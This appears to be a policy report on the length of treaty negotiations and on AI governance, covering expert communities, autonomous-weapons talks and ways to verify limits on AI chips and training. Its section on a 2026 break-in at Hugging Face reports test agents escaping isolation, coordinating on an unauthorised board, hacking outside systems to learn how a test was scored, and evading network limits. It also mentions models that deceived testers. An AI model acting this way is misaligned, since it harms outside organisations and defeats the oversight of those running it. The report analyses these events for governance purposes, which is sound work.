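To test such ideas on many negotiations, researchers can use survival analysis, which lets them include unfinished talks without treating today as the end date. Treating it that way would make negotiations look shorter than they are. Medical researchers use survival analysis to estimate how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a study.

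Take six invented negotiations. Three finished, after 1, 2 and 4 years. One has been running for 3 years so far and two have been running for 5. Each time a negotiation finishes, the researcher asks what share of those still being followed it represents:

| Years since talks opened | Talks still being followed | Talks that finish | Estimated share still unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 = 83% |
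| 2 | 5 | 1 | 83% × 4/5 = 67% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 67% × 2/3 = 44% |

The calculation counts the negotiation that has run for 3 years as unfinished in years 1 and 2, then leaves it out because nobody knows whether it will end in year 4. The estimated share of unfinished negotiations falls below half in year 4, so the median length is 4 years. The median for the three finished negotiations alone is 2 years.

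A common extension, the Cox model, compares the rates at which different kinds of talks finish. If talks among many countries finish at half the rate of talks between two, a negotiation among many countries that is still running at the start of a month is about half as likely to end that month as one between two countries.

The method works well if the unfinished talks are otherwise similar to the rest, but less well when talks have collapsed. The negotiations on atomic energy in the 1940s and on biological inspections in 2001 produced no agreement, and treating them as unfinished would assume that they would eventually have succeeded.

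### Fixed terms and first proposals

*International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations* (Gilligan and Simonelli, 2006) introduced a dataset of 170 negotiations because nobody had collected such data for a large number of agreements on different subjects.

*Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2015) tests Fearon's idea most directly. If states hold out because they expect to live with the terms for a long time, they should settle faster when the agreement will soon expire. In a random sample of agreements on various subjects, those without a fixed term took twice as long to negotiate as those with a fixed term or a short expected life. Bearce and colleagues therefore suggest that negotiators in a hurry can add an expiry date, if they accept a less durable agreement.

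The difference is large and in the direction Fearon predicted, but fixed terms may not have caused all of it. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) argues that states use fixed terms as insurance against events they cannot foresee. Agreements with fixed terms may therefore differ from the others in ways that also affect the length of talks. START and New START both had fixed terms, but START took far longer to negotiate.

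Who makes the first proposal also seems to matter. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, examined 168 agreements and found that when an intergovernmental organisation made the first proposal, talks on security took longer and talks on other subjects were shorter. One possible reason for the longer security talks is that powerful states make their own proposals when they want a quick result, and leave the harder problems to organisations such as the United Nations. If so, keeping the organisation out would not speed up the talks.

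### More countries and wider subjects

Trade agreements provide some of the best data because there are so many of them. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, used a Cox model to study 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. They searched news reports for the dates when governments announced that talks would begin and that a deal had been reached. The average gap was 28 months.

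By these estimates, doubling the number of countries involved lowers the rate at which talks finish by about 36 per cent. Talks between countries in different regions finish at about half the rate of talks within one region. Richer countries and those more open to trade finish sooner. But the sample contains only agreements that governments signed, so even a survival model cannot correct for leaving out the talks that failed.

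World trade talks have generally taken longer as more countries joined. In 1947, 23 countries finished the first round in six months. The round that began in 1986 took 91 months and had 123 participants by its end. The next round opened in 2001, grew to 153 participants, and was still unfinished more than ten years later. But 38 countries completed the 1950–51 round in seven months, and a later round with only 26 took 22 months, so the number of countries does not fully explain how long a round takes.

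The subject of the talks also affects how long they take. *Seal the Deal?* (Lechner and Wüthrich, 2016) covers 198 trade negotiations since 1990. Democracies usually finished sooner than other governments, but that advantage disappeared when a deal required them to go further than their earlier agreements on about a fifth or more of the usual provisions. Services, investment, intellectual property and product standards were especially difficult.

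They also estimated which countries would start talks. Countries whose earlier agreements had little in common were less likely to begin negotiating, but when they did, their talks took no longer than others. Studying only the length of talks would therefore miss that this kind of disagreement had stopped many negotiations from starting.

### From agreed text to ratification

For the steps after negotiation, Mazzega, in *Environmental ratification moves*, gives median times for 51 environmental treaties adopted between 1958 and 2018:

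| Interval | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption to a state's signature | 35 days | 1.4 years |
| Signature to ratification | 2.7 years | 3.8 years |
| Adoption to a state's ratification | 5.1 years | 8.1 years |
| Adoption to entry into force | 4.4 years | 4.7 years |

Average ratification times are higher than the medians because a few states take decades. The median also varies greatly between treaties. It was 328 days for the Paris climate agreement but more than 13 years for a 1997 convention on international rivers. These figures cover only states that eventually ratified, so they understate how long a government should expect to wait for a particular country to join.

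Signing is much easier to speed up than ratification. In the three months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the number of states that had signed a convention against financing terrorism rose from 42 to 131, but many of them took much longer to ratify it. Elsig and Milewicz use this example to introduce *The Politics of Treaty Signature*, their study of 52 treaties from 1990 to 2005.

One study's hypothesis was that diplomats who help write a treaty become attached to it and persuade their governments to sign. The study used the size of each country's mission to the United Nations in New York as a rough measure of participation. Each additional representative was associated with a 0.8 to 1.9 per cent higher rate of signing. A state with 19 representatives signed at 1.14 to 1.37 times the rate of a state with two. Mission size had no significant effect on ratification.

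Counts of the delegates each country sent to the talks were available for 13 prominent treaties. For these treaties, each additional delegate was associated with a 1.5 to 5.3 per cent higher rate of signing. The apparent effect on ratification disappeared once other differences between countries were taken into account.

The difference between signature and ratification is plausible, because diplomats can advise a minister to sign but have little say in parliament. It also suggests a limit on what expert communities can achieve through contacts at negotiations. The evidence that taking part changes diplomats' minds is weaker, because governments that already care about a treaty may both send more people to the talks and sign sooner. Elsig and Milewicz controlled for wealth and military power, but these do not measure how much a government wanted a particular treaty.

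### Do strict treaties put states off?

*Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties* (Onderco and Vignoli, 2025) uses survival models to study how quickly states ratified disarmament treaties between 1976 and 2020. States joined more slowly when a treaty imposed stronger legal obligations, and faster when its rules were precise and when it gave more authority to outside bodies, such as an inspectorate or a court. States with active rivals took longer to ratify, and there was only weak evidence that allies encouraged them to ratify sooner.

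In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026) used an Uppsala University database of 128 agreements to study states that had signed arms control agreements without ratifying them. They found no significant link between the number of verification methods in an agreement and the share of signatories that had failed to ratify it. If anything, agreements with more verification had slightly fewer such states. They think domestic politics is the main obstacle, but they base this on earlier research and individual cases rather than on the database.

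The study came out of a two-day research event, and its figures need to be read with care. Its database lists the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as 100 per cent unratified, but the negotiators had made it a political agreement so that the US Senate would not have to vote on it. The database also lists 33 states that had signed the Arms Trade Treaty without ratifying it, while more recent United Nations records list 25.

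Both studies count against the idea that states sign strict treaties and then balk at the inspections. But neither can rule out that demanding inspections delays agreement, because treaties with inspectors reach the ratification stage only if the main governments have already accepted them. States that dislike inspections can prolong the talks, as with chemical weapons, or reject the draft, as with the biological protocol. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also doubt that the result fully applies to AI, since a company, unlike an army, can move to a country with looser rules.

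### The years before talks open

All these studies start counting when talks open or when a text already exists, so they leave out the years between a warning and the first formal talks. For the Montreal Protocol, for example, counting from the start of talks would cover only nine months of the 13 years between the warning and the agreement.

Most of the treaties in these samples deal with trade, the environment, human rights or crime rather than dangerous technologies. Simonelli's study and Elsig and Milewicz's study cover only multilateral treaties, so they leave out bilateral agreements such as SALT I and the INF Treaty.

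The Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data*, the project behind the Uppsala database, is developing data on arms control negotiations and implementation as well as agreements. To measure the full time from warning to agreement, researchers would also need a list of warnings, including those that no agreement followed.

Such a list would also help show how much verification affects the timing of agreements. Fearon points out that states have little reason to bargain seriously over a deal they do not expect to be able to enforce. His examples are the partial test ban and the talks on limiting missiles that followed the arrival of spy satellites. A missing verification method could therefore delay an agreement for decades without lengthening any negotiation in these datasets.

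## The AI governance community and what it has produced so far

No agreement followed several early warnings about AI. In 1951 Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said in a lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In a 1960 essay quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that this catastrophe was coming nearer as machines became more capable. He added that people might be unable to stop a machine once they had started it, so they should make sure it had the purpose they really wanted.

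Wiener's 1960 essay is a reasonable choice for the first warning, because he was well qualified and named a specific danger. But no machine of his time could do what he feared, and hardly anyone worked on the problem for the next forty years. The wait for an agreement on advanced AI has lasted 66 years if we count from the essay, or almost twelve if we count from January 2015, when AI researchers began to organise.

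### From a few writers to an organised field

In 2000 the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found a small institute that soon turned to the dangers of machines smarter than people. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the argument that such machines could be dangerous. Many early recruits came through effective altruism, a movement that started in Oxford and tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers.

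In January 2015 a new American non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, brought AI researchers to Puerto Rico to meet people who studied long-term risks. They launched an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI beneficial, and Elon Musk gave $10 million for grants. The institute held a second meeting in January 2017 at Asilomar, where biologists had discussed recombinant DNA in 1975. The meeting produced 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 per cent of the participants. One was that countries should avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons.

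The 1975 meeting had much more effect than the 2017 principles, because the biologists' main funder enforced the resulting rules. No funder or government enforced the 2017 principles, and the companies building AI had never paused their work.

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking laboratories to pause their largest training runs for at least six months, but none did. Frazier (2024) concludes in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* that the letter drew headlines but did nothing to slow AI's momentum.

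A second statement, published in May by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, was one sentence long. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. More than 100 leading scientists and other prominent people signed it, including Chinese academics. It called for no particular policy, so people who disagreed about policy could sign it.

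### What the new institutions can do

The British government made frontier AI the main subject of its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and invited China despite criticism at home. The summit produced the Bletchley Declaration and led to a new kind of government body, the AI safety institute, which studies the risks of advanced systems. Britain and the United States each announced one, and ten jurisdictions had launched one by February 2025, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025).

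Scientists and governments set up several other bodies in the same period:

| Body | Started | What it does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | October 2023 | Chinese and Western scientists meet and issue joint statements | Speaks for no government |
| British and American institutes | November 2023 | Test frontier models and do safety research | Cannot block a release |
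| International AI Safety Report | May 2024 | Reviews the evidence on capabilities and risks | Recommends no policies |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | February 2025 | Represents China abroad and advises its government | Does not itself test models |
| UN scientific panel | August 2025 | Summarises research for governments each year | Cannot prescribe policy |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | August 2025 | Gives all member states a place to discuss AI | Cannot adopt binding rules |

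The British institute has tested whether models pose dangers such as helping a beginner launch a cyberattack, but it depends on companies for access. Its American counterpart is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Newer institutes have moved away from the original purpose. When France and India announced theirs in January 2025, neither country mentioned that advanced systems might be hard to control.

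The safety report is the field's nearest equivalent to the scientific assessments that supported the ozone negotiations. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, leads it. The interim version drew on scientists from 30 countries, including China and Saudi Arabia. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) praises it for admitting uncertainty. The second full edition, published in February 2026, has more than 200 pages and 1,451 references.

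The two UN bodies came out of the Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted in September 2024. The General Assembly created them in August 2025 and appointed the panel's 40 experts in February 2026 over American objections. It planned for the dialogue to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and in New York in 2027.

The European Union has passed a binding law, the AI Act, which puts duties on companies that sell the most capable models in the EU. The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, but it concerns human rights and democracy, and exempts national security. Neither is an agreement between the main AI powers about frontier systems.

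### Chinese experts and their own institute

The scientists' dialogues resemble the early Pugwash conferences. At the first dialogue, in October 2023, Chinese and Western scientists called for coordinated action to prevent uncontrolled development of frontier AI. In Beijing the following March, they discussed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University and one of the conveners, also warned a Shanghai conference in 2024 that AI would eliminate people if they did nothing.

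Singer and colleagues interviewed dozens of people and surveyed hundreds of Chinese media reports and Communist Party documents to trace how people like Yao got an official platform. Some Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s, but officials were more concerned with politically sensitive content. After Bletchley, experts with government connections began to want a Chinese counterpart to the new institutes. Several said so on a conference panel in Beijing in June 2024, and in July the Party's leadership made a system for supervising AI safety one of its goals. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute.

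The China AI Safety and Development Association finally appeared in February 2025, at a side event of the Paris AI summit. It is a network of existing universities and research centres, so the government did not have to choose among them. Some of its members test models, but the association itself seems to have no domestic duties. Its leaders say the government supports it. Singer and colleagues find this credible, but could not establish the exact relationship.

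In this account, experts spread ideas about safety from one political system to another without a treaty, much as Adler and Haas thought they could. But Singer and colleagues think the Chinese government backed the association mainly because it wanted to take part in international discussions. Joining discussions requires little sacrifice, and China's leaders put economic growth first, so compulsory tests that delayed Chinese models would be better evidence that the experts had changed the government's mind.

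### The new Asilomar Process

Specialists in older weapons have also begun to work on AI. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research institute, brought more than 100 experts from universities, governments, national laboratories and AI companies to Asilomar on 8 and 9 April 2026 to discuss how AI may affect nuclear and biological weapons. In *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) explain that they wanted both AI companies and weapons specialists present because companies may be the first to notice a new capability, but weapons specialists are better able to judge whether it creates a real danger.

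The meeting launched what the organisers call a new Asilomar Process, intended as a standing forum. Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) published its first product, a set of seven principles, in June as *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*. Under the principles, people must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and developers should assess dangerous capabilities before they release a model. AI used to monitor nuclear or biological activities must also meet existing standards for explaining its conclusions.

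The principles give little detail on how anyone would carry them out. The conference secretariat adopted them on the basis of the discussions, whereas participants voted on the 1975 and 2017 statements, so the principles are weaker evidence of what the hundred experts agreed on. The process may matter more for bringing together arms control specialists, who know how negotiations work, and company scientists, who know the models.

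### Studies of the community

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, whose work Frazier quotes, studied how people worried about catastrophic AI risk became a single epistemic community. They looked at online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A typical recruit might join a student group, read *Superintelligence*, get career advice and then take a job at an AI company while following the same forums. Members took the community's ideas with them into companies, universities and policy organisations.

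Money from a few donors helped. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried funded a large grant programme, the FTX Future Fund, which supported many of these organisations. It dissolved within a year when his exchange went bankrupt, but the community survived. Ahmed and colleagues describe how the community works but do not measure its effect on policy. Their account suggests caution about agreement within the community, because people who share funders, forums and training may not have reached their views independently.

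Cross would count these close ties as a strength, but they also have a drawback, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. By building their own intellectual world, researchers escaped some of academia's bad habits but may have lost some of its strengths. Frazier finds the community more varied than its critics suggest, noting that it includes lawyers, philosophers and people who build AI for a living and would lose money under strict rules.

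In *Existential Risk*, a William & Mary thesis, Kalish (2025) applies Haas's theory to the United States and China between 2015 and 2024. He finds that the AI safety movement acquired many features of an epistemic community but had no lasting influence on policy in either country. In Washington, early interest under President Biden gave way to political division and pressure for deregulation. Chinese experts had official support and posts, but the government put ideological conformity and national security first. Kalish concludes that competition between great powers can sideline even a strong expert community.

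His explanation fits what critics of Haas would predict about technologies with military value. But both of his cases are great powers in the same race, so he can't compare them with a country outside it. Companies that wanted fewer rules could have produced much the same result in Washington.

### Where the experts agree and where they split

The community only partly fits Haas's definition. Its members all want to prevent large-scale harm, but they disagree about which harms to prioritize. AI ethics researchers concentrate on harm that systems already cause, such as discrimination, while many safety researchers worry about future catastrophes. A network analysis of more than 6,000 papers found that the two groups work mostly among themselves, with few people connecting them. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that the field should cover all research aimed at reducing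 harm from AI. That definition would include both groups, but many safety researchers use a narrower one.

Many experts accept that criminals could misuse advanced systems and that people might lose control of them, but they disagree greatly about how likely loss of control is. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton take the risk of extinction seriously, while Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, has dismissed it.

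Standards of proof are perhaps the weakest point. Seismologists could check their methods against real explosions, and atmospheric chemists could measure chlorine over Antarctica. But nobody can safely test a system capable of taking over, so researchers rely on forecasts, arguments and experiments with weaker models. Companies have reported tests in which models deceived people or pretended to accept human values. Singer and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive but growing. The International AI Safety Report helps by setting out what is known, though it does not promote a single definition of safety.

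The AI governance community still has no common policy aim. Most of the field supports testing models before release, but some would then let development continue and others would stop it. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people could lose control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He called on researchers to leave their "default path." According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and demanded a pause in advanced development and a ban on superintelligence.

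The arms control experts of the 1960s were divided too, but they had a specific proposal to unite around, a treaty limiting missile defences. AI experts have no proposal as specific to offer governments.

### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

A different group of experts has spent much longer in UN meetings. Human rights organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013 to oppose weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The person who switches on such a weapon may not know which target it will hit, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains. Some of these weapons do not use AI, and many drones do not count as such weapons because a person chooses the target.

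Diplomats began discussing autonomous weapons in May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that has separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The laser protocol was an encouraging precedent, because states had agreed to it in 1995, before any army used such weapons widely. After three rounds of informal meetings, a formal group of government experts began work in November 2017.

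The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, and may not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. The disagreement is over whether machines that make these judgements need extra rules. Campaigners and many governments favour banning weapons that people can't meaningfully control and restricting other autonomous weapons.

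The convention works by consensus, so a single state can stop a decision. In December 2021 its review conference failed to agree on any step towards new law. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots blamed a minority of states, including the United States and Russia. Two years later members gave the expert group the narrower task of formulating elements of an "instrument" by the end of 2026, without deciding whether it would be binding.

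The group finished those elements. Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks, reported that in early 2026 the group's chairman asked governments not to bring up new ideas, and that some participants complained the draft had dropped agreed wording on making weapons predictable and reliable. By August, more than 70 states were ready to negotiate, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026).

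The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The conference had to cancel some formal meetings because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

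The experts now have two more years to write an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement". Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026 and that the Red Cross said states had missed an opportunity.

Support varied with the question. In October, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, but in November only about 100 wanted binding rules. Neither majority was enough, because the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus.

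The length of the talks is also hard to state. They began more than twelve years ago, and the formal expert group has existed for nine years. But the members have never agreed to negotiate a treaty, so on a strict definition negotiations have not started. The agreed elements could still save time later, as the seismologists' preparatory work did for the nuclear test ban.

Supporters could also negotiate outside the convention. When it failed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate elsewhere, and they had a treaty text in less than a year. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the treaty still did a great deal of good because many of the countries that used mines did. An agreement on frontier AI without the United States and China would leave out most of the leading developers.

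### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly looking for information about how the test was scored.

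Other cases came out soon afterwards. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. In September OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got around its network restrictions.

These events come close to a warning shot, since they showed in public what researchers had previously described in papers. They did not do anything like the damage of Chernobyl or Covid-19. By early December, governments and companies had responded in several ways:

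| Response | Status | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses, August and September | Voluntary | OpenAI alone decides when to resume |
| Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI, September | Announced | Either company can change its mind |
| White House accord, September | Voluntary | First deadlines fall on 31 December |
| Federal Trade Commission investigation | Binding, under existing law | No new rules for AI |
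| US–China dialogue and alert channel, September | Announced | Second round set for 27 November |
| US–China understanding on military AI, November | Announced | No written text |

### What the companies promised

OpenAI first paused part of its training for two weeks in August. After the September incident it stopped training its most capable models and said it would resume once it had better safeguards. The biologists' pause of 1974 covered everyone in the field, but OpenAI's competitors were free to continue.

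On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that companies bring in outside evaluators, coordinate the pace of development, and support cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators working inside a company could see far more than those testing a finished model from outside. But the other two steps need rivals to act together, and within days Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

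The American government preferred promises to regulation. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), both by law firms, describe the same four layers of control:

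1. Each company monitors its models during training and use, including for attempts to hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor reviews both.
4. An independent committee of the company's board reads the audits and makes sure that managers act on them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal means of enforcement. Each company hires its own auditor, whereas the inspectors who checked Soviet missiles worked for the United States.

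The accord has since become somewhat more specific. On 3 December, officials met the six signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) and set some dates. The companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a report from the Singapore broadcaster CNA. They will only "aim" to have their board committees meet by the January date. A federal task force is also due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February. It adopted its charter in October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

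### What Washington and Beijing agreed

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led a discussion of AI in September during the two countries' regular economic talks. The two sides agreed to set up a channel for reporting major incidents and to meet again before the end of the year, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news outlet UDN. Officials had already held one meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, though the report calls the September discussion the two countries' first AI dialogue. No regular meetings followed the one in Geneva.

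Trump and President Xi Jinping endorsed the plan at the White House later that month. Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reports that Bessent said in November he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release. An alert channel is a modest measure, comparable to the 1963 telephone link or the duty to report nuclear accidents. It doesn't require either country to change how it builds AI, and unlike the duty to report nuclear accidents, it isn't set out in a treaty.

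The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. The closest Chinese statement is Xi's remark that AI should always remain under human control. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports the remark without mentioning the armed forces.

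Trump's own position is unclear. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. At the regional summit in Shenzhen the same week, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Three days before the leaders met, his administration restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips.

### Did the incidents bring agreement closer?

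The best evidence that the break-in mattered is that the White House accord includes a request for companies to keep their models out of other people's computer systems. Few people outside the field had worried about that a year earlier. The accord came eleven weeks after the break-in, and the alert channel was agreed at about the same time.

The order of events weakens the case that the break-in prompted some of the other responses. In June, a month before the break-in, Trump had already ordered a voluntary scheme for examining models before release. Axios reported that the trade commission's investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role, although Baker Botts presents the investigation as part of the reaction to the summer's breaches. The US–China channel grew out of trade talks that would have taken place anyway, and as with Chernobyl, an existing forum made a quick response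 easier.

Judged by the five conditions used for earlier warning shots, this case had a fairly clear cause, but governments' incentives were not aligned and no detailed solution was ready. The quick measures were also the ones that required little sacrifice. Kalish's explanation fits reasonably well, since neither Washington nor Beijing gave up any advantage over the other, and Washington tightened its chip controls while the talks continued.

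It is still early to call the test a failure. The December meeting on the accord took place less than five months after the break-in, while the Montreal Protocol took 28 months from the discovery of the ozone hole.

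## How ready experts are to verify an AI agreement

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the American and Chinese presidents may have agreed in November 2026 to keep people in charge of military AI, but that neither government has explained how that would work. Such a promise is hard to check, because a weapon looks much the same whether or not a person approved its last shot. Rules on how companies train frontier models would be easier to check, since training takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres.

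### What inspectors would have to check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways to check where AI chips are, whether known chips are carrying out a large training run, and whether test results come from the model a country says it tested.

Chips have the same role in these plans as uranium had in the Acheson–Lilienthal report. Anyone can copy data, software or a finished model, but a chip is a physical object that few companies can make. In the Center for Humane Technology's 2026 interview *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, said that Nvidia designs about 90 per cent of the world's AI chips and that Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of those.

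Verification is difficult because the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one (called inference). Most proposals would restrict large training runs and allow most inference. But the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford, points out that an inspector standing next to a computer can learn almost nothing about what it is computing without special tools.

### Finding and counting the chips

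Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if a government let them in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspection as "currently deployable", but adds that visits take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

Fist estimates that the world has about 20 million AI chips, and that 10,000 inspections a year would give 90 per cent confidence that they are all where they should be. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 nuclear inspections a year.

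Random sampling keeps the number of checks manageable. Suppose someone has secretly moved 5,000 of the 20 million chips from their declared sites. If inspectors check single chips at random, about 9,200 checks give them a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. Scher and Thiergart expect that several groups of 5,000 chips could work together on a large training run from different places, so even one group that size could matter.

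Sampling cannot find chips that nobody declared. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and finds that they focus more on controlling chips at monitored sites than on finding hidden ones. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A search of public sources located only a minority of the world's chips, though it covered only large sites.

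Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as developers learn to build dangerous models with fewer chips. They propose tracking every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, so that inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts. Until tracking begins, each year's production adds to the number of chips inspectors would have to search for.

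Some chips can help prove their own location. A server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Fist says Nvidia has already built this feature, and the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, deals with location checks. The weak point is the secret digital key a chip uses to sign its replies, because anyone who extracted it could answer from somewhere else.

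### Checking what the chips are doing

One approach resembles the IAEA's accounting for nuclear material. The owner of a data centre records every job its chips run, and inspectors verify enough of the record to show that the unverified chip time was too short for a banned training run.

Suppose an agreement bans runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. A data centre has 10,000 chips, each of which performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second:

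- In 30 days the chips have 7.2 million hours of working time between them.
- Inspectors verify 7 million of those hours.
- The other 200,000 hours are enough for 7.2 × 10²³ operations, which is below the limit.

After a second month like this, the unexplained hours would add up to more than the limit. The inspectors would then have to verify a larger share, or show that the unexplained work in one month did not continue in the next.

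Inspectors could check an entry in the record by rerunning part of the job and comparing the results. Each side would need to trust the computers used for the rerun, because the job might contain commercial or military secrets. The owner would also have to save a digital fingerprint of the data when the job first ran, a short code that matches only the original, so that nobody could rewrite the record later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes taking the fingerprint where a cluster of chips connects to the outside world, rather than at each chip.

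Other methods reveal less about the work. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that answer questions in text. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still answer questions but could not efficiently join a larger training run. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could set this up with minor changes to existing equipment.

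Inspectors might also tell training from inference by the electricity a chip draws. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a prototype that uses measurements from an Nvidia H200. A related set of recordings includes training hidden inside declared inference, which is the kind of cheating inspectors would need to catch. Scher and Thiergart expect work to be difficult to identify from power use when a state is trying to disguise it.

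The most ambitious idea is to attach a secure processor to every AI chip. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared job, and might destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. But in the 2026 interview Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, said that protecting such mechanisms against a determined state was still well over a year away.

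### Checking a model's test results

When a government tests a rival's model, it needs to know that the rival has supplied the right one, and the rival needs to know that the testers cannot steal it. Some recent Nvidia chips have a protected area that runs only code both sides have approved and shows neither side the other's data. The Oxford group says this already works on a limited scale for less sensitive computations, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a powerful state.

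Even a secure test may not measure the danger that worries governments. Scher and Thiergart describe the science of testing models as in its early stages, so inspectors might prove that a model passed a test without knowing whether the model is safe.

Egan thinks experts from other countries should help to confirm the results. In 2020, during a wider political dispute, China left live Australian lobsters to rot in its ports while they awaited checks for traces of metal. Australia tested its lobsters and found nothing wrong, but its findings did not settle the matter. Two rivals arguing over an AI model could reach a similar deadlock.

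### How much is possible now

In 2025 Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, examined which agreements states could verify. They made four pessimistic assumptions so that their conclusions would hold up if conditions got worse:

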